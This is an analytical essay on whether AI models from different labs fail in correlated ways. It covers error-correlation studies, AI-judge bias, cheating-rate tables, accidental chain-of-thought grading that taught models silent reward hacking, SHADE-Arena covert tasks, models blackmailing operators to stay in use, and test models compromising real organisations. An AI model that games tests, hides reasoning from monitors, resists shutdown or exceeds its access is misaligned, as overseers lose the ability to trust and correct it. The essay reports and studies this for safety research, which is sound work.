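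One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which have been through post-training, so post-training may contribute to it. But nearly all the models studied predate the spread of R1-style reinforcement learning, and the trend could be different in newer ones.

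### How much agreement should we expect?

Both comparisons need a figure for how often unrelated models would agree, and the usual way of calculating it doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions. Each has a 90% chance of being right on the 50 easy ones and guesses on the 50 hard ones. Neither model's answer influences the other's.

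If two models independently answer a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and each gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, each scores 70% overall. Based on those overall scores alone, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of questions. They actually agree in this way on 82% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. Goel and colleagues' measure is then $(0.66 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58) \approx 0.19$, which would suggest a modest link between the models even though they share only the difficulty of the questions. They are also both wrong on 13% of questions instead of the expected 9%. Eckhardt and Lee explained the same effect in ordinary software, where independently written programs fail together more often than their average failure rates predict because some inputs are harder than others.

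Looking only at questions both models miss doesn't fully solve this, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If three quarters of the mistakes on a four-option question go to one option, and the rest split evenly between the other two wrong options, unrelated models will pick the same wrong answer on 59% of the questions they both miss. The average agreement on Helm was 60%.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two leaderboards with question difficulty included. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the Kim study.) They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

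$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, and $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the formula also accounts for tempting wrong answers. They then looked for correlation that the formula didn't explain. Much of the correlation found in the earlier studies disappeared, and some pairs of models went from strongly positive to slightly negative correlation.

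Goel and colleagues thought question difficulty was unlikely to explain the similarity between models, since models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. But that comparison tests whether similarity differs between hard and easy questions, not how much agreement comes from having both kinds in one test.

Researchers who include difficulty have to estimate it from the models' answers, which can hide the correlation between the models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the models seemed almost unrelated, because any question they all failed was treated as hard. The correlation appeared when other companies' models were added, some of which could answer those questions. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, a simple kind of classifier, which should resemble one another because they learn in the same way.

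Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of joint failures. Such a baseline could give each model its own chance of success on each question, and set that chance to 0 or 1 to match what happened. Every failure would then be expected, leaving no correlation to explain. Researchers must therefore decide beforehand which kinds of agreement they consider normal.

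Some correlation between models' errors on Hugging Face seems real. When Jo and colleagues used two dimensions of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters. The clusters matched who made the models and how they were made more closely than they matched overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects. On HELM, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models are nearly independent or so alike that the test can't detect the similarity.

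The right baseline depends on the question. A developer relying on two models to catch each other's mistakes needs to know how often both fail on the requests they will actually get. These failures matter equally to the developer whether they come from a shared recipe or from requests that are hard for all models, so adjusting for difficulty would make the pair look safer than it is. Measuring the effect of a shared recipe does require adjusting for difficulty, although this can also remove some of the recipe's own effect.

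### Forecasts and metaphors

A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a prediction site. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and Gemini's errors had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74 with those of the other two. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average correlation.

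Spiro concludes that the three models act like one oracle with some noise. If their errors were equally large and each pair had the average correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts would reduce random error only as much as averaging those of 1.2 independent forecasters.

Forecasters' errors can be correlated just because their forecasts are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters know nothing, and their predictions scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, on questions where yes and no are equally likely. Both will usually be too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, higher than any pair in the study. Spiro's comparison figure for people, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from earlier research on different questions, so we can't use it to work out how much of the models' correlation comes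 from sharing outcomes. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is more direct evidence of a shared bias.

Open-ended requests have no right answer, so Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared models' answers with each other. They gave more than 70 models 100 such requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They scored the answers' similarity with an embedding model, which represents a text as a list of numbers. Among the 25 models they report in detail, average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their advertisements for a phone case shared some phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' outputs may explain the similarity, but say the exact causes remain unclear.

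Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it looks beside the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by unrelated answers to different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of answers from a single model scored above 0.8. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, but a much smaller excess than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

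Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When asked for a metaphor about time, these models compared it to a river in 80.5% of answers. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models might be repeating what people write. Neither study can rule this out, because neither has a usable sample of people's answers. Asking the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés made the answers measurably more varied, so the similarity depends on how people prompt the models as well as how labs trained them.

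These results matter for safety mainly because someone might ask several models for ideas, such as ways a safeguard could fail, and assume that the answers cover more possibilities than they do.

### Cheating rates are far apart

Models that give similar answers can still behave very differently as agents. The security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

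The table shows results for eight of the 20 models tested. The Claude and Grok results come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
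| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these labs use reinforcement learning, which can lead to reward hacking, yet the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. They belong to different generations and probably differ in size, so Google may well have changed its recipe between them. Either way, a safety claim for Neon that rests on its low cheating rate would be badly wrong for Flash, and someone who knew only that both came from Google would have no reason to expect the difference.

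InternetUA also reports that open-weight models from NVIDIA, Z.AI and Moonshot were among the worst. NVIDIA's models may have inherited the behavior from Z.AI's GLM models, since NVIDIA has trained on their answers. But Grok and Gemini Flash, both closed models, did even worse, and all of these developers may just have done less to prevent cheating.

Models that cheat at different rates can still have related failures. Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on every task where GPT-6.2 Astra did, the correlation between them could be no higher than 0.07, because Astra cheats so rarely and Flash so often. Checking for this overlap requires results for each task, not just each model's average.

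The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much narrower range in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden code without going outside set limits. All of the models tried to cheat. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates for the five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

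| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

In AISI's test, Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's, whereas OpenAI's did best in Gray Swan's. The two tests used different models and tasks, so OpenAI may have improved its training between the two sets of models, or the two companies' models may have different weaknesses. AISI found no clear relation between cheating and capability, and suspects that the details of training, including alignment training, have a large influence on cheating. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor may have missed some cheating.

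Companies also can't assume that a remedy tested on one model will work equally well on others. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, and all but one cheated when the prompt didn't mention cheating. Forbidding cheating in detail and threatening automatic failure lowered the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the anti-cheating prompts increased cheating in four models.

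### Tests by rivals and governments

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that every model it tested, from both companies, would at least sometimes try to blackmail a simulated operator to stay in use. All except OpenAI's o3 showed some sycophancy. But in tests of simulated misuse, o3 behaved more like Anthropic's models than like OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which helped much more readily.

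OpenAI's tests found that models handle uncertainty differently. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them but also made more things up. A score that counted only false answers would favor the Claude models, while one that counted only useful answers would favor o3 and o4-mini. Neither score would show that the two companies' models fail in different ways.

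The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak technique, an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents running on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, without any filters that DeepSeek's own service might add, but anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

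The original R1's recipe included safety training, so a safety stage is apparently very weak evidence of how safe the resulting model is. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found heavy censorship in Chinese but much less in English, so two models can behave alike in one language and differently in another.

Jailbreaks that work on one model also tend to carry over more often to models with similar internal representations.

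### When one model grades another

Most large safety tests use a language model to grade the answers, and testers often choose one from another company to avoid favouritism. Goel and colleagues found that this isn't enough, because judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. The study had nine judge models mark free-text answers from other models without an answer key. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

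Kim and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. The error in a model's mark is then

$$P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{judge wrong, model right})$$

Suppose a judge that is right on 80% of questions marks two models by comparing their answers with its own. The first model is right on 60% of questions. It and the judge are both wrong on 15%, and they give the same wrong answer to three in five of those, which earns the model 9 points it doesn't deserve. It loses 5 points on questions that only it gets right, so its mark is 64%. The second model is right on 90% of questions, and it and the judge are both wrong on 8%. If they also give the same wrong answer to three in five of those, the model gains 4.8 points but loses 12, so its mark is 82.8%. The gap between the two models is 30 points, but the judge's marks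 put it at 18.8.

Something similar can happen when a model grades answers for safety. If the judge and the model it grades both fail to recognize a request as dangerous, the judge will pass a harmful answer. If the judge is more cautious than the model, it may mark down answers that are fine. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against answers whose correctness is known. For safety, that means having people label some of the tested model's answers.

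A panel of AI judges can also share a bias. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that reward models and models used as judges matched those ratings less well when the raters disagreed with one another. Labs that train on such judges' preferences may all push their models towards the same kind of answer, even where people would be happy with several kinds.

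### Shared recipe or shared reading?

After all the corrections, two labs' models may still make the same mistakes more often than expected. The labs probably used similar post-training methods, but they also trained on much of the same web text, and comparing the finished models can't separate the effects of the two. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, models from the same developer agreed more, but the cause could be anything a company's models share, from pretraining data to suppliers.

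Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, so that distillation within a company wouldn't distort the result. But labs also train on answers from one another's models, including some picked up from the web, so one lab's post-training can influence another lab's pretraining.

The evidence on why models make similar errors is mixed. The stronger trend among instruction-tuned models suggests that post-training makes models more alike, while Spiro's results hint that the similarity comes from pretraining text. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters and the models leaned too far towards yes or no on largely the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. But this correlation is based on five topics, and it was −0.28 for questions settled after the release.

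A better test would compare two labs' base models, then compare the finished versions. If the finished models were more alike than the base models, post-training would be the most likely cause, though the comparison would have to account for accuracy, which also tends to rise during post-training. The test wouldn't work well for refusals, because base models hardly refuse anything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base models behind their main products, so outsiders can't run this test on the models with the most users.

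## Case reports: the same failure at several labs

Comparing released models can show that two labs' models fail in the same way, but rarely shows why. A lab investigating its own failure can examine its training code, test set-ups and logs, so incident reports sometimes identify the cause. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed that they had accidentally graded models' written reasoning during training. It also emerged that year that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into real computer systems during safety tests. Nothing in the public reports suggests that any of these failures came from another lab's papers, data or models.

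### Why labs avoid grading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought can reveal that it intends to cheat even when its answer looks fine. The usual way to use this is to have one advanced AI model watch another's actions and read its reasoning (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). How well this works depends on the watched model's monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that monitorability may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025).

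Grading the reasoning is one of the decisions that can do damage. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task, and all eight pass the tests, but four of them cheat. In two of those four, the model writes in its reasoning that it is going to cheat. If the reward depends only on the tests, all eight attempts earn 1, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from them.

If a grader also reads the reasoning and gives 0 to the two openly dishonest attempts, those two get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58. Training then makes open cheating less likely, but it reinforces silent cheating just as strongly as honest work. Overall cheating may fall for a while, but a monitor that reads the same reasoning can no longer measure how much is left.

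### Anthropic's error

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) discloses that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already found another, much smaller exposure in Opus 4.6's training.

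The effect of the exposure depends on how the reward code used the reasoning. A program that checks the figures in a finished spreadsheet is unaffected by the reasoning, but a preference model that receives the full text may give an answer a lower score because of something in the reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that preference models received the reasoning in some cases.

Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason covertly or keep secrets. On SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, success in transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than those models, so the error may not be the cause. In another test, the model did just as well on mathematics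 problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase. The model apparently wasn't hiding information in its choice of words on these problems, but the test can't rule out that it left some of its reasoning unwritten.

The error did limited damage to Anthropic's safety claim because the company relies on the model's reasoning less than one might expect. Anthropic doubts that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. But it argues that Mythos Preview can't do sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a topic without writing about it, so the model should be worse at complicated tasks it has to hide. The error would have done much more damage to a safety claim that depended on the model admitting bad intentions.

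### OpenAI's error and Redwood's review

OpenAI found its own case after building a system to detect this kind of grading and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research, a safety research group that saw an early draft of the company's analysis, examines it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. In some of the training for recent OpenAI models, the language models that scored attempts could also read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts, though Redwood couldn't tell whether this meant 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or of one part.

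OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Its graders gave similar rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and a monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score didn't change. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood mostly agrees, but describes a possibility that the published evidence can't exclude. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only then. The grader would have penalized such a wish in 1.5% × 0.1% of attempts, or 15 per million. (Redwood gives 150 per million, which is ten times too high.) The model could learn to stop mentioning such wishes while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same.

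A leading lab's training runs are so large that even fifteen in a million may not be negligible. Redwood also considers a case in which seeing the reasoning changes 1% of the grader's scores, too few for OpenAI's comparison to detect. If the whole run had ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, up to 1.5 billion of them would be affected. In further experiments by OpenAI, grading the reasoning didn't noticeably change it. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood finds them convincing for the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but a habit of occasionally mentioning bad intentions might disappear much sooner.

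Redwood's reviewer says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The reviewer puts the chance that the grading suppressed signs of misaligned goals at perhaps 3%. If it did, the model's reasoning would probably still show when it was trying to do something harmful. The bigger loss would be earlier evidence that it had bad goals.

The review also depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing its post, but kept the size of the training run secret for commercial reasons. Redwood calls the post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that OpenAI would select its evidence to reassure people.

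Redwood mainly criticizes both companies' processes. It quotes two of its staff, who wrote about Anthropic's errors that outsiders can't trust a company's safety assessments if the company can't be confident that development is going to plan. Today's models may not be dangerous enough for this mistake to matter much, but the same carelessness with a more capable model could matter a lot. Redwood nevertheless thanks both companies for disclosing what happened.

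### Google's small training run

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

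Anyone who counted those words would have thought hacking had more than halved, when it had increased. If 26% more signs of hacking means 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in those words therefore overstates how many hacks became silent, probably because the model also used fewer telltale words when it did mention a hack.

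In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

### Why the three findings differ

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training affected | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | A small run outside production |
| Likely pressure on the reasoning | Incidental, and none where the reward code ignored it | Incidental, with no measurable effect on rewards | Direct, from a penalty for shortcuts |
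| Test of the effect | General tests of covert reasoning and secrecy | Reward comparisons, a monitorability score and one rerun | Silent and openly discussed hacks, with a comparison run |
| Finding | Effect unknown | No large effect | Silent share of hacks more than tripled |

These findings are compatible. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, and Google then measured whether the model still mentioned shortcuts, where an effect was most likely. OpenAI's graders mostly judged something else, and its broad score could miss a change in one rare kind of statement. Anthropic has no version of Mythos Preview trained without the error, so it can't separate the error's effect from the effects of other changes between models.

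Google's result shows that grading the reasoning can hide misbehaviour, but the run was too small to show how much grading would have that effect in a production model. OpenAI's result puts an upper limit on the damage in two of its models. That limit can't be assumed to hold for Mythos Preview, where a larger share of episodes was exposed and the graders were different. The share alone isn't a reliable guide to the harm, since exposing 8% of episodes to a program that ignores the reasoning could do less harm than exposing 1% to a grader that penalizes it.

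The common cause was probably a working practice. To train a reasoning model, a lab has to connect thousands of tasks to graders, and it is easy to pass a grader the whole transcript by mistake. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same errors without sharing code because their task was easy to get wrong in particular ways, and the same may be true of these labs. The recipe still affects how much harm the mistake does. Grading by language model, now common for open-ended tasks, makes the mistake more serious because a language model can react to anything in the transcript.

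An error of this kind can affect later models too. Anthropic trains new models early on with transcripts from older ones, which learned from still older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood has the same worry about OpenAI. It thinks this inheritance, or a tendency for training on answers to change the reasoning as well, could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. If a second lab trained on such transcripts, its model could learn to keep harmful content out of its reasoning even if that lab had never graded a chain of thought.

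OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports part of this. In that study, reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, and base models that predicted text better could do more without written reasoning. Control matters because, as OpenAI explains elsewhere, a model that can change its reasoning when it knows someone is watching may look safer than it is. Nearly every recipe of the last two years includes these ingredients, so monitorability could decline at several labs even if none repeated the grading mistake.

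*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's pre-release tests to track the properties that make models monitorable, and reports that many are weakening, some faster than expected. Labs have different starting points, though. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini models have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

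### Tests that reached real companies

The second set of incidents began with Irregular, a supplier that runs cybersecurity tests for several AI labs. In some of these tests, a model has to find secret information on another network. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each confirmed that a model had compromised a real system during Irregular's tests.

Anthropic's account is the most detailed. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, each involving a different organization, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. When its search led to real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic had relaxed its usual safeguards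 to measure what the models could do. None of the three organizations had noticed the intrusion.

Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that an OpenAI model reached the internet and compromised a website with the same name as the test's fictional target. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured test environment at Irregular. In early August, Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement in its own case. Irregular's spokesperson told Martin that all three companies had run into "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

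Two other incidents from the same summer are easy to confuse with these.

| Incident | Models | How they reached outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | The test environment was open by mistake |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | The models escaped from a closed test environment |
| AISI's test | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | AISI had allowed internet access |

The difference affects what we can learn about safeguards from each incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models got past a barrier, so that barrier was too weak. Irregular's tests had no barrier to get past, despite the headlines about escapes. In AISI's test, the model was meant to have internet access, and the failure was that it used that access against real software developers. Treating the three as one trend would mix up failures of containment, configuration and judgment.

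### A supplier's mistake or similar models?

On one reading, the Irregular incidents have little to do with the models, because Irregular set up its tests wrongly and its clients' models did the tasks they were given. Anthropic found no sign in its runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own. If so, Irregular's mistake was a common cause, like the tsunami at Fukushima, and the incidents at the three affected labs are not independent warnings.

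Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, instead argues that a model that pursues its objective by any available means will cause harm wherever someone leaves harmful means available. He starts with a chess experiment in which OpenAI's o3, told to beat an opponent it couldn't beat fairly, hacked the game in 88% of runs. An earlier model, o1-preview, had tried to in 36%. Ward sees the same pattern in the summer's incidents, which by August had reached at least three labs and companies that never agreed to take part.

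Both readings can be partly right, because an incident needs an opportunity and a model that takes it:

$$P(\text{incident}) = P(\text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{model goes ahead}\mid\text{opportunity})$$

Irregular's mistake made it more likely, for every client, that a run would give the model a chance to reach a real target. Comparing the models requires knowing how often each one goes ahead when it has that chance, and nobody has published enough to estimate that. Dividing Anthropic's three incidents by 141,006 runs gives about one in 47,000, but most of those runs may never have given the model the chance. The models went ahead in 3% of the runs that did if there were 100 of them, and in 0.03% if there were 10,000.

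The test instructions may also make the models look more alike than they are. Any capable model that believed them would treat the systems it found as fair targets, whatever its post-training. The more informative runs are those in which the model came across evidence that the systems were real. In those runs, Anthropic's older models carried on, but the newest model involved stopped. This difference within one company suggests that later training, or greater ability to notice the evidence, can change the outcome, though three incidents are too few to be sure.

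A fair comparison would give every model the same opportunity many times. That summer, Anthropic ran the right kind of test, using simulations designed to provoke misbehaviour in models from six companies. Gray Swan's cheating rates, measured on the same tasks, differ almost eightyfold between models, so models probably also differ in how likely they are to take such an opportunity.

### Recipes, practices and evaluators

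Comparing recipes would not reveal the cause of either case, and the remedy depends on the cause. If a shared recipe causes a failure, labs have to change their training, and a model built with a different recipe may be an alternative. Accidental grading comes from a lab's working practices, so each lab has to search its own code. A lab can learn what to look for from a rival's warning, but the rival's fix won't repair its own pipeline.

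Until it is corrected, a fault in a shared evaluator affects every client, including labs whose recipes have nothing in common. Switching from Claude to a Meta model would have given no protection in this case. A single correction can fix the fault for all clients, and Irregular says it now has no open issues and is writing guidance on containment. Mercor supplies data to several labs, which creates a similar exposure, as its breach showed.

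Shared evaluators can also make safety evidence less independent. If one company tests three labs' models with the same flawed exercise, all three good results may be wrong for the same reason. A buyer who sees three safety reports could easily count them as three independent confirmations. To avoid that, the reports would have to list who ran each test and on whose systems.

### The failures nobody reports

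Case reports are a poor guide to how common these failures are, because they include only those that a lab noticed and disclosed. Irregular refused to tell Martin whether other clients had the same problem. OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of its models had begun colluding to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). OpenAI found its accidental grading only after building a tool to look for it. A lab that lacked such a tool, or was less willing to publish, would appear to have a better record.

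Anthropic discussed the grading of reasoning again in its August risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists this under the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". Anthropic comes up often in this section, at least partly because it publishes long accounts of its own mistakes.

Disclosure can also make failures look more correlated than they are. Anthropic reviewed its 141,006 runs because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so it was looking for a failure that a rival had already reported. It might never have mentioned the review if it had found nothing.

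## Rules and assurance documents: when one model's safety evidence may count for another

Labs release new models every few months and would rather not repeat every safety test each time. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, allows them not to if a new model meets its criteria for being "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already on the market.

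The Code is a voluntary document written by independent experts. The European Commission published it on July 10, 2025 and accepts it as a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, NVIDIA and the six Chinese companies in the US advisory are not listed, but they still have duties under the Act if they offer a covered model in the EU. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code informs how the Commission judges other ways of complying.

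In September 2026 the Commission's page on the Code still mentioned no revision of the text, but enforcement had changed. Since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### The EU's test, condition by condition

The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a new model can pass it for harmful manipulation but fail it for large-scale cyberattacks. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

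The lab first needs a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has been through the chapter's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) has its report.
- The lab has "sufficient visibility" into the model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a lab's own models, and for any model on which the lab has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
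- The lab has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The date rule allows models that nobody assessed under the Code to serve as references. In a July 2025 statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as covered models already on the EU market. But a new model must also be no more capable than its reference, so o3 cannot be a reference for the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

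The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- After working through the possible risks, the lab foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The lab may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The lab knows of no difference, in safeguards or anything else, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

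If a lab is unsure of its measurements or of the reference model's details, it must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The Code gives no figure for the margin.

None of these conditions requires a shared recipe, which may be a change from an earlier draft. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based on the third draft, has a section on "safely derived models". METR's August 2025 version replaces it with one on "similarly safe or safer models". Similarity is the better basis because deriving a model from a safe one can remove its safeguards.

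The benchmark condition is weaker than it looks because it mainly measures what a model can do. Differences in how models tend to misbehave count only if the lab knows about them, so a lab that had never measured cheating would have no difference in cheating to report. Gray Swan's cheating rates differed widely even among Google's models, and nobody could have predicted that from capability scores.

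### What a lab can skip

If a new model passes the test for a given risk, the lab no longer needs independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release. After release, the lab doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every risk the lab has identified, the lab can stop sending the AI Office an updated report every six months.

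The lab still has to identify risks, run its own evaluations, report serious incidents and, before release, give the AI Office a report that includes a justification for each condition of the test. So outside scrutiny is almost all that the lab can skip.

If the reference model later loses its status, the lab has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. If a lab has justified three smaller models by comparison with one large one, and then finds that the large one helps with cyberattacks more than anyone thought, the case for all three weakens at once. The reference has become a common cause of failure in the safety evidence, even if the models themselves would fail on different requests.

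The Code lists a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" as an example of grounds for updating a report. A lab can judge similarity for this purpose from public information alone, without access to the other model's weights. A rival's incident can therefore oblige a lab to reassess its own model, even though the rival's clean test results don't count as evidence that the lab's model is safe. This asymmetry seems right to me because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while false reassurance could do much more harm.

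### Three ways to reuse a recipe

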